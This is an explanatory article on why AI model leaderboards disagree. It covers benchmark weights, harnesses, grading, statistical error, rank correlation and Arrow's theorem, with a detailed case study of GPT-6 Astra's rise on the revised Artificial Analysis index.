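# Why language model leaderboards disagree, and how test design decides which model ranks first

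## How test results become a ranking

A language model leaderboard is a published list that ranks AI models by their results on tests or by people's votes. Developers cite leaderboards when they release a model, and customers use them to choose one. Most leaderboards use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Different leaderboards often rank the same models differently, and the order on a single leaderboard can change even when the models don't. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, changed the tests behind its main leaderboard, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released the day before, rose to second place.

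The simplest leaderboard sorts models by their score on a single benchmark. A weighted index averages scores from several benchmarks, and each benchmark's weight is its share of the average. In a public vote, people pick the better of two models' answers, and the site turns the wins and losses into Elo-style ratings. A larger gap between two models' ratings means the higher-rated model is more likely to win. In an AI-graded comparison, another language model picks the better answer instead of a person.

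### From task to total

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted index of nine benchmarks. Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, is tested and ranked on it in the same way as every other model. The table gives the main design choices from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* as of November 2026.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Grader | How a task earns credit | Weight |
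|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 91 | Three AI models | Pass/fail checks and comparisons with other models' work | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 657 | Program | Share of objectives met; zero after a forbidden action | 5% |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 100 | AI model | Only if the answer meets every criterion | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code changes) | 132 | Program and AI model | Zero if the code fails any blocking check | 15% |
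| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 66 | Program | Only if the work passes the test suite | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) | 70 | Program | Only if the work passes the test suite | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 40 | Grading server | Correct answer | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 3,000 | AI model | Correct answers count for 10%, avoiding false ones for 5% | 15% |
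| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 | AI model | Answer matches the reference | 10% |

The designer first chooses the tasks, which determine what the ranking measures. Mistral Large 4's command of Hindi or Swahili does not affect its rank here, because Artificial Analysis measures other languages on a separate index. The tasks must also be hard enough to separate the leading models. When those models all score near the top of a benchmark, testers call it saturated. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, for that reason. The designer must also decide how many tasks to include and whether to publish them.

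Next, a harness runs the tasks. This is the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory, and reads out its answer. On AA-Briefcase, the model works in a sandbox without internet access and may take up to 500 turns, while AutomationBench-AA allows only 50. Such limits affect some models more than others. In another office-work test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took an average of 24 turns per task and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. A 50-turn cap on that test would probably have cut Fable off on many tasks and hardly affected Astra.

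Test designers must also decide how to extract the answer from a model's reply. For multiple-choice tests, Artificial Analysis instructs the model to finish with a line such as "Answer: C". If a program cannot find that line, it tries up to eight other patterns in turn. A stricter designer would mark a reply wrong if it lacked that line.

Then a grader marks the work. A program can do this when the outcome can be checked by computer, such as whether repaired software runs. Open answers have to be judged on their meaning, and on HLE-Diamond an AI model compares each one with the reference answer. An office report has no single correct version, so for AA-Briefcase the company draws its judges from a panel of models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to limit any bias toward one developer's style.

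A scoring rule turns the marks into a number. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria across 100 tasks, or about 13 per task. An answer that meets 12 of 13 criteria scores zero under the benchmark's all-or-nothing rule but would score 92% with partial credit. Compared with partial credit, the all-or-nothing rule favors models that finish a few tasks perfectly over models that do most of every task. AA-Briefcase results must also be converted, because they are Elo-style ratings and the other benchmarks produce percentages. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so 100 rating points become 5 percentage points on that benchmark and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points on the index. A different divisor would change how much the same lead adds to the index.

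The designer then combines the scores into a total. Sebastian Raschka's public gallery of models lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general tasks. Each category counts for a quarter of the total, which is 26.0. If knowledge work counted for half and the other three categories split the rest equally, the same answers would score 30.9. If science counted for half instead, they would score 21.7.

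No measurement can settle which of these weightings is right, because that depends on what the ranking is for. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* sets out separate indexes for finance, law, health and other fields, and weights each capability by how often it comes up in that field's work. At a given weight, each question also counts for more when a test has fewer of them. CritPt's 40 problems and HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions each make up 10% of the main index, so one CritPt problem affects a model's total as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions.

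Before sorting the totals, the designer has to decide what counts as one entry. Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much computation they may use to reason before they answer. GPT-6 Astra has five such settings, and Artificial Analysis lists index scores for it from 43 at the lowest to 57 at the highest. A leaderboard that shows each model at its best setting and one that shows each at a moderate setting can rank models differently even if they use the same tests.

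### How weights alone can reverse an order

Suppose model A scores 80 in coding and 60 in science, and model B scores 70 and 72. With equal weights, A averages 70 and B averages 71, so B leads. If coding carries 60% of the weight, A's average is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 72 and B's is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 72 = 70.8, so A leads with the same test scores. The two models tie when coding carries about 54.5% of the weight.

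Changing the weights can reverse the ranking only because each model leads in one subject. If A led in both, it would rank first under any choice of weights.

With real models, changing the weights of a test's parts can preserve the ranking or alter it. *StoreBench* (2026), in which models run a simulated online store, scores business results, reliability and continuity. It ranked seven models under three weightings, and the top four stayed in the same order each time. Lower down, Gemini 3.8 Flash led GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.552 to 0.538 when reliability made up 20% of the total, but trailed it by 0.608 to 0.619 when reliability made up 40%. Longer lists have more pairs of models that could swap places. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applied 10,000 random sets of weights to a leaderboard of 4,576 models and six benchmarks. The leader changed in 38% of the draws, and in 12% when the weights stayed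 close to equal. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

### Kendall's tau

A rank correlation measures how closely two ordered lists agree. The one used here, Kendall's tau, is the number of model pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

One leaderboard ranks four models W, X, Y, Z, and another ranks them X, Y, W, Z. Of the six possible pairs, the leaderboards disagree on the order of two (W and X, W and Y) and agree on the other four. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs they agree on minus the number they disagree on, divided by the total number of pairs, so here it is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and exactly reversed rankings have a tau of −1. A tau of 0 means the rankings agree on half the pairs, as two randomly shuffled rankings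 would on average.

Tau weights all pairs equally. Swapping first and second place lowers it as much as swapping the bottom two, although readers care far more about the swap at the top. Two lists can therefore have a high tau and still rank different models first.

### When a lead is too small to be an order

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its designers could have asked, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary from sample to sample. For questions marked right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. A model that gets 70% on a 200-question test has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. Its 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 64% to 76%. The gap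 between two models is affected by the errors in both scores, so its standard error is larger, about 4.6 points for two models near 70%. A lead of less than about 9 points on such a test could easily be chance, so it isn't enough to establish which model is better. If the coding and science tests taken by models A and B had 200 questions each, the standard error of the gap between their totals would be about 3.2 points under either weighting. That is larger than the leads of 1 and 1.2 points that put a different model first under each weighting.

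Test designers can narrow the margin of error by comparing two models question by question, because many of the same questions are usually hard for both. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the standard error of the gap between their scores on the 200-question test from 4.6 points to 3.2. Designers can also repeat the test. Epoch AI, a research group, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which averages out luck in the models' answers but not luck in which questions the test contains. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, even unlimited repeats would cut the standard error by only about 42%.

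The formula can also overstate a test's precision. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that error bars of this kind are usually too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Related questions also make a test less precise. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 arithmetic problems from a collection in which each template had many variants. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. A model that can solve one variant can usually solve another, so extra variants add little information.

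A model's rank can have an uncertainty interval, just as its score can. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, estimated the range of ranks that each of 15 models could plausibly hold on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. When they considered only the questions in the test, the models separated clearly. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all possible subjects, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. The wider intervals are the relevant ones for most people who consult a leaderboard, because they have new tasks in mind.

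### Different targets and different errors

Two leaderboards can disagree because they measure different things. A coding leaderboard that ranks model A first and a science leaderboard that ranks model B first may both be correct, and adding questions to either will not make them agree. A reader choosing between the two models needs to know which leaderboard's questions are more like the work the model will do.

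Leaderboards can also disagree because they measure the same thing with different errors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows a social science distinction between a capability, which nobody can observe directly, and the measurements of it, each with its own faults, such as a confusingly worded question. Some of this error shrinks as tests grow. *STRABLE* (2026), a study of models that analyze data tables, derives how well two independent benchmarks of equal size should agree. The expected disagreement falls exponentially with size, at a rate that depends on the pair of models hardest to tell apart, so the order of nearly equal models is the last to become stable.

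That result covers sampling error only. If a harness or scoring rule favors one model, adding questions will not remove the bias. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two cybersecurity benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench. Their rankings of the same 10 models had a tau of only 0.29 on scoring software vulnerabilities and 0.24 on identifying attackers. The benchmarks' incompatible rules for extracting answers, handling aliases of attacker groups and scoring are a likely cause, though the comparison does not isolate them from other differences.

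Leaderboards can disagree because the models' scores are close together or because the tests measure different things, and often both are true. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranks 21 AI models by their skill as graders, using three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which concerns people's preferences, all 21 scored within 13.5 points of each other, so small errors could move a model several places. On JudgeBench, which concerns objective correctness, the scores spanned 60.4 points. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and nineteenth on JudgeBench, but the two ranks alone cannot show how much of that drop comes from the close scores on MT-Bench and how much from the difference in what the benchmarks measure.

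A benchmark's name does not establish what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to test. A shared answer format, such as multiple choice or free text marked by an AI model, predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models better than a shared concept did. When models were ranked by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, the ranking was closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. A typical BBQ item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

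## GPT-6 Astra: a new set of tests moves a model from fifth to second

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), called it the world's most intelligent model and reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The same day, Artificial Analysis gave Astra a score of 61 on version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 66. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, released a day earlier, also scored higher than Astra (Willison, 2026).

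On September 4, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.1.1 with version 4.2. Astra now ranked second, behind Fable 5.1 and ahead of Sol by 4 points. In version 4.3, released on September 7, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 and Sol scored 47.

Astra's score fell from 61 to 53, but the newer versions contain harder tests, and almost every leading model scored lower on them. Between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, Sol lost 14 points, Fable 5.1 lost 13 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 63 in August, lost 12. Astra rose in the ranking because it lost only 8.

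### Joint fifth and eighth of 202

Even before the tests changed, two sources gave Astra different ranks for the same score of 61. Seo (2026) reported in the South Korean outlet iNews24 that Astra was joint fifth of 202 models, while Artificial Analysis' own model page, *GPT-6 Astra (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, listed it as eighth of 202.

Both ranks can be correct. Artificial Analysis displays index scores as whole numbers, and at least one other model, Sol, also had 61. If four models scored above 61, every model at 61 is joint fifth. A list sorted by unrounded scores breaks those ties, so Astra would be eighth if three other models at 61 were ahead by a few tenths of a point. Effort settings could also produce the gap, because the full list may include a second setting of Fable 5.1 or Opus 5 that the charts, which show only 27 entries by default, leave out. The published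 figures fit either explanation.

The 202 models are Astra's comparison class, out of 643 that Artificial Analysis has tested, according to the same page. The company compares a proprietary model with others in its price range, and Astra is in the top range, above $1 per million tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill for text). The difference between fifth and eighth place meant little for a reader choosing a model, because less than a point may have separated them.

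### What each version changed

Artificial Analysis had set the old weights in June, when version 4.1 shifted the index toward agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools. It gave the largest weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations that the company adapted from an OpenAI dataset. Version 4.1.1, in August, kept the same tests but used new AI graders and a corrected edition of one test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, although Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

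The September versions went further. The table gives the weights in percent.

| Test | v4.1.1 (August 6) | v4.2 (September 4) | v4.3 (September 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (work tasks) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | – | 15 | 15 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service with tools) | 14 | 5 | – |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | – | – | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 16 (version 2.1) | 10 (version 2.1) | 10 (version 4.0) |
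| SciCode (scientific code) | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 6 | – | – |
| CritPt (physics) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | – | 10 | 10 |
| Share with private questions or answers | 18 | 40 | 45 |

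The first column uses the June weights because Artificial Analysis announced no new ones with the August patch. The weights for version 4.2 follow from its announcement of version 4.3, which lists every weight and explains that Terminal-Bench kept its share and AutomationBench-AA took over τ³-Banking's 5%.

Version 4.2 added two tests and gave them a quarter of the index. Three older agentic tests lost the same total weight, with GDPval-AA down 10 points, τ³-Banking down 9 and Terminal-Bench down 6. The new version also removed GPQA Diamond, which was saturated. Artificial Analysis said the new weights were meant to reflect real-world use and make the index harder to game, since developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen.

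The company also changed how it scored some of the tests it kept. It corrected errors in the answer key of AA-LCR, recalculated the ratings on GDPval-AA and stopped counting slow but correct SciCode programs as failures. A model's result on an older test could therefore change even if its answers stayed the same.

### How much each test contributed

Comparing Astra's and Sol's scores on each test gives an estimate of where the 4-point lead in version 4.2 came from. Each test contributes the difference between the two models' scores multiplied by the test's weight, with 20 rating points counting as 1 percentage point.

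On AA-Briefcase, one of the two new tests, Astra's rating was about 85 points higher than Sol's. This gap converts to 4.25 percentage points and, at a weight of 15%, adds 0.6 points to Astra's lead. On GDP.pdf, the other new test, Astra met every criterion on 33.2% of tasks and Sol on 28.2%, which adds another 0.5 points.

Astra scored lower than Sol on GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis first reported a gap of about 80 rating points, then revised it to about 45 after recalculating the ratings. It also reported that Astra used only about half as many turns per task as Sol, but it has not shown that this caused the lower score. The gap lowered Astra's index score by 0.8 points at the test's old weight, and by 0.2 points at half that weight with the new ratings.

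The largest single gain was on AA-Omniscience, a test that was already in the index. It measures, among other things, how often a model gives a false answer when it does not know the right one. That rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra.

The table shows the same calculation for all three versions. The row for other tests is the reported lead minus the known contributions.

| Test | Astra's result minus Sol's | v4.1.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 |
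|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | About +85 rating points | – | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| GDP.pdf | +5.0 points | – | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| GDPval-AA | About −80, later −45 rating points | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | +41 points | +1.6 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | +4 points | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | +19.2 points | – | – | +1.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | About +8.5 points | – | – | +0.4 |
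| All other tests | | −1.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Reported lead over Sol | | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Astra gained 4 points on Sol in version 4.2. The two added tests account for about 1.1 of those points, the smaller penalty from GDPval-AA for another 0.6, and the higher weight of AA-Omniscience for 0.5. The remaining 1.8 points come from the other tests, for which Artificial Analysis changed both the weights and the marking. Because the company rounds its scores, this remainder could be off by as much as 2 points in either direction, though an error that large is unlikely.

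τ³-Banking is a plausible source for part of the remainder, because its weight fell by more than that of any other test in the group. If Astra trailed Sol there by 10 points, cutting the weight from 14% to 5% would add 0.9 points to Astra's lead. The arithmetic does at least show that Sol outscored Astra on average across the seven other tests in version 4.1.1. Astra's unchanged total of 61 therefore concealed a large gain in one area and losses in several others.

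Not all of the new tests helped Astra against its other rivals. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 took the top two places on AA-Briefcase, the test with the most weight in the new index. GDP.pdf favored OpenAI. Fable 5.1 came third on it with 26.2%, 7 points behind Astra. That lead gained Astra 0.7 index points on Fable 5.1, and Astra gained at least as much on Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.3.

But GDP.pdf has only 100 tasks. By Miller's formula, the gap between two models scoring near 30% has a standard error of up to 6.5 points, so Astra's leads over Sol and Fable 5.1 on this test could both be due to chance. The scores soon changed, and Artificial Analysis's September 9 report gives Astra 31% and Sol 27%.

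### A harder Terminal-Bench

Version 4.3 changed only two tests, and one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, accounted for most of Astra's rise. Astra scored 59.1% on it, against 52.0% for Fable 5.1, 49.0% for Opus 5 and 39.9% for Sol. The test has harder tasks than Terminal-Bench 2.1, revised instructions and different limits on time and computing power.

Artificial Analysis also switched harnesses at the same time, from Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that works the same way for every model. The version 4.3 results therefore don't show how much of a change in score came from the new tasks and how much from the new harness. The company's separate Coding Agent Index provides a check, because it runs each model in a coding tool, and OpenAI's models run in OpenAI's own tool, Codex. In that setting, Astra scored 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Sol scored 37%. Astra's 19-point lead is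 the same as in mini-SWE-agent, which suggests that the lead comes from the model and the tasks.

With 66 tasks, the gap between Astra and Sol has a standard error of at most about 8.5 points, so the 19-point lead is probably real. Astra's 7-point lead over Fable 5.1 could be due to chance, and it contributed 0.7 points to an index on which the two models tied.

AutomationBench-AA, the other new test, has 657 tasks, so its results are more precise. A model must carry out business workflows in simulated applications such as Gmail and Salesforce while following a company's rules. Zapier, which makes software for automating such work, built the original benchmark, and Artificial Analysis changed the scoring to give partial credit. Astra led with 68.5%, ahead of Grok 4.6 at 66.7% and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.AI, at 62.2%.

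Artificial Analysis also reports how often each model completes every objective without breaking a rule. Astra did this on 41.6% of tasks and Fable 5.1 on 32.1%, so counting only perfect tasks would have put Astra 9.5 points ahead. With partial credit, Astra led by at least 6.3 points, since Fable 5.1 was outside the top three. The test counts for 5% of the index, so the choice between the two scoring methods could change the index by only a few tenths of a point, though that is enough to break a tie.

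The tie at 53 also depends on the weights. Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase and SciCode, and Astra did better on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench-AA. If Terminal-Bench had kept its August weight of 16% and SciCode's weight had been reduced by the difference, Astra would have scored higher than Fable 5.1.

### The revised report on Astra

Artificial Analysis also rewrote its report on Astra, at the same web address. In the original opening, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reprinted, the company wrote that Astra used fewer tokens than Sol for similar performance on the Intelligence Index, but that higher prices outweighed the saving. The version dated September 9 opens with the finding that Astra ties Fable 5.1 for the lead on both of the company's main indexes, at lower cost.

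The second of those indexes, the Coding Agent Index, had changed too. The table compares the scores in the two versions of the report.

| Model | First version (September 3) | Revised version (September 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65 | 55 |

Astra's lead over Sol grew from 2 points to 7, and it drew level with Fable 5.1, which had been 3 points ahead. When Artificial Analysis announced version 4.3, it said it would soon add Terminal-Bench 4.0 to the Coding Agent Index. The revised report lists that test among those behind the new scores.

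The other two tests are SWE-Atlas-QnA, which has questions about existing code, and DeepSWE, which has programming tasks. Astra scored 62% on SWE-Atlas-QnA and 68% on DeepSWE, while Sol scored 54% and 72%. The three tests seem to be weighted equally, since a simple average gives Astra its published score of 62.0 and gives Sol 54.3, within rounding error of its published 55.

We can use this to estimate the scores on the test that Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced, presumably an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. If the old index also averaged three tests, and the results on the other two stayed the same, Astra's total of 67 requires about 71% on the old test and Sol's 65 requires about 69%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 56% and Sol 37%, so Astra's lead grew from about 2 points on the old test to 19 on the new one. This one harder test can account for nearly all of the change in Astra's lead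 over Sol on the index.

The change in tests also raised the reported cost of using Astra. An average Intelligence Index task cost $1.67 under version 4.1.1 and $3.26 under version 4.3, although the model's price per token was the same. The comparison in the opening changed too, because Astra was now tied with a different model. It was expensive compared with Sol, which had the same score on September 3, but cheap compared with Fable 5.1, which had the same score on September 9 and cost $7.63 per task. Both statements were correct when the company made them, but a customer who read only the first could reasonably have made a different decision from one who read only the second.

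### Results from Epoch AI and Vals AI

Other testers' results help show whether the first ranking was an outlier. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by fitting a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks. Astra came first with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164 and Sol with 162. Astra's four-point lead over Sol is a fifth of the gap between GPT-5 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have 150 and 130 on the scale described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

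Epoch AI also calculates scores for single fields. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, which means that it did as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general score of 170. In software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Mathematics may explain part of the disagreement with Artificial Analysis. None of the tests in versions 4.1.1, 4.2 and 4.3 is devoted to mathematics, although some questions in Humanity's Last Exam require it. Astra's strength in mathematics, the field where it stood out most on Epoch AI's index, could therefore do little to raise its rank on the Intelligence Index, before or after the revision.

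In coding, Epoch AI and the first version of the Coding Agent Index both put Astra behind Fable 5.1, but the revised index puts the two models level. Within that index, Astra beat Sol by 19 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and lost to it by 4 on DeepSWE. Which of these models is better at coding therefore depends on which kinds of coding the tester includes.

The French magazine LeMagIT reported on September 4 that neither Artificial Analysis nor Vals AI, another company that tests models independently, had found a major advance. It said Astra's strengths were agentic programming and a much lower rate of hallucination, meaning false answers. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) found that OpenAI had changed several of its own figures after publishing its launch post.

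### The dispute over the timing

Some critics thought the score of 61 showed that the index had missed a real advance. Seo cites the technology news site The Decoder, which wrote that existing benchmarks had failed to capture Astra's progress, and a Reddit user who asked how far anyone could trust a benchmark that scored Astra no higher than Sol. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had called the model a generational leap, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had said that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Both have a commercial interest, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on.

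The critics were partly right. Terminal-Bench 4.0 revealed a difference between Astra and Sol that the older tests barely registered. OpenAI's launch post also emphasized computer use, in which a model operates programs through the screen, and none of the nine tests in version 4.1.1 measured that skill directly. But the old index did register the fall in false answers and Astra's weaker results on GDPval-AA. Leaving out those weaker results would have overstated Astra's performance.

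One day after the disputed score, Artificial Analysis changed the index and Astra moved up. This raises the question of whether the company revised its tests because it disliked the result. Four days after the launch, Artificial Analysis added Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench to the index, two of the five benchmarks that OpenAI had featured at the top of its launch post. A tester who already knows how a model did on the candidate tests can favor it by choosing among them, even without intending to.

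Artificial Analysis said in its version 4.2 announcement that it had been preparing version 5 for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable while several developers released major models. It said it was bringing some of the planned changes forward because the field had moved so fast in the preceding weeks. The company added in its version 4.3 announcement that each change "stands on its own merits".

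George Cameron, a co-founder of the company, defended the revision in a ZDNet Korea interview (Jang, 2026). He said that it was not a reaction to any particular event, that the company applies the same tests to every model, and that scores and ranks naturally change as the tests keep up with what models can do. He was answering a question about Motif Technologies, a South Korean developer that had lost out in a government competition despite a high score on the index. His answer is general enough to cover Astra too, but he was not responding to the suspicion about Astra.

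There is good evidence that the company had planned the content of the changes. Its September 3 model page for Astra already lists AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA as evaluations outside the index, and it gives AA-Briefcase ratings for 94 models, which nobody could have assembled in a day. Version 5 ranked Astra second with 57, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. It kept all four tests added in September and dropped GDPval-AA, continuing the change the company had begun by cutting that test's weight. A company trying to help Astra would also have been unlikely to give the largest weight to AA-Briefcase, which two Anthropic models led.

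The choice of date is harder to defend. Months of preparation explain which tests the company added, but not why it added them on September 4 instead of in August or October. The company says it acted because of the pace of recent releases, and Astra was the most recent. Applying the same tests to every model does not remove the concern, because those tests can still suit one model better than another. If a company revises an index mainly when a result looks wrong, the index will drift toward what people already believe about the models.

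One earlier case counts against the suspicion that Artificial Analysis works this way. It released version 4.1 of its index on June 16, a week after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which had gone straight to first place, nearly 5 points ahead of any other developer's best model. Under the new version, Fable 5 led OpenAI's best model by 60 to 55. The company had revised the index soon after a launch even though the result did not need fixing, and the lead barely changed. One case can't establish the company's motives in September. The company could have avoided much of the argument by publishing the new weights before it tested Astra, or by reporting scores on both versions for the first few weeks.

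## HELM and the Epoch Capabilities Index: ways of combining scores

Artificial Analysis moved Astra up its ranking by changing the tests. Combining the same test scores in a different way can also change a ranking.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has used its open-source testing framework, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, to run a series of public leaderboards. The early general ones, HELM Classic and HELM Lite, ranked models by mean win rate. A model's win rate on a test is the share of the other models that it beats, and its mean win rate is the average across all the tests.

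In March 2025, CRFM launched a leaderboard that ranks models by mean score instead of mean win rate. Its announcement, *HELM Capabilities* (2025), gives two reasons for the change: mean win rate depends on which models are compared, and small differences in score can reverse ranks.

### How weaker models can change the leader

Suppose model A beats model B on tests 1 and 2, and B beats A on test 3. If they are the only models on the leaderboard, A has a mean win rate of 2/3 and B has 1/3. Then models C and D are added. Both rank below A and B on tests 1 and 2, and between B and A on test 3.

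| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before C and D join | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| B, before C and D join | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| A, after C and D join | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| B, after C and D join | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 7/9 |

A and B have the same test scores as before. A still beats everyone on two tests and no one on the third, so it stays at 2/3. B now beats two of its three rivals on tests 1 and 2 and all three on test 3, so it gets 7/9 and takes the lead.

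The reversal happens because mean win rate measures the gap between two models by how many others finish between them. C and D finish between B and A on test 3, so A's loss there now counts for more, while no model finishes between A and B on the tests that A wins. B's developer could therefore have put B in first place by releasing C and D, two weaker models.

CRFM's other reason concerns close scores. HELM Capabilities started with 22 models and five tests, so under the old rule, overtaking one model on one test would have added 1/21 × 1/5, or about 1 percentage point, to a model's mean win rate, regardless of the size of the gap. If six models had been within a point of each other on a test, the lowest could have raised its mean win rate by almost 5 percentage points by scoring little more than a point higher. The same improvement adds about 0.2 points to a mean score.

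Gemini 2.0 Flash came first on the new leaderboard with a mean score of 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674 and DeepSeek v3 with 0.665. Stanford CRFM attributes the win mainly to Gemini's high score on Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad-level mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on two of the other four tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and was one of only two models consistently in the top five. The announcement lists no mean win rates, but the old method of ranking by them could well have put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first. Averaging scores also lets one bad result lower a model's rank more. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked lower overall because they did comparatively poorly on Omni-MATH.

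### Arrow's theorem

The problem with mean win rate is an instance of a general result about voting. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to leaderboards by treating each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. With at least three tests and three models, no rule that uses only the models' ranks on each test can satisfy all of these conditions:

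- No single test dictates the final order regardless of the others.
- If every test ranks A above B, the final ranking does too.
- The final order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two models. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- The rule works for every possible combination of test results.

Mean win rate violates the condition about irrelevant alternatives, because C and D changed the order of A and B. A natural fix is to compare each pair of models separately and rank the one that wins on more tests higher. A would then beat B by two tests to one, whichever other models were on the list.

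But comparing models in pairs, by which one wins more tests, can fail to produce a ranking. One of Zhang and Hardt's examples has nine tests and three models, here called P, Q and R. From best to worst, the order is P, Q, R on four tests; Q, R, P on three; and R, P, Q on two. P beats Q on six tests, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five, so whichever model the leaderboard ranks first, another beats it on a majority of the tests.

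Such circles arise only from certain combinations of results, but Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must handle every combination. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), a later response, looks for a way around the impossibility result and draws on earlier work about when majority decisions are consistent. In a classic case from that work, the candidates can be arranged in a line so that each voter has a favorite position and likes candidates less the farther they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, majority comparisons then always give a consistent order. Finding out whether a leaderboard's tests follow such a pattern requires checking their results.

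Combining test scores differs from counting votes in two ways. Voters have a claim to an equal say, but a leaderboard's designer may weight tests differently or drop some. Also, a ranked ballot does not record how strongly the voter prefers one candidate to the next, while scores show whether B beat A on test 3 by 1 point or by 30. Arrow's theorem does not cover rules that use this extra information. For example, when a leaderboard averages scores on a fixed scale, adding new models cannot change the order of A and B.

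### What an average assumes

An average treats a point on one test as equal to a point on any other. Zhang and Hardt point out that a test whose scores vary much more than the rest can largely decide the ranking. Averaging also rewards the same amount of effort more on a test where scores are easier to raise.

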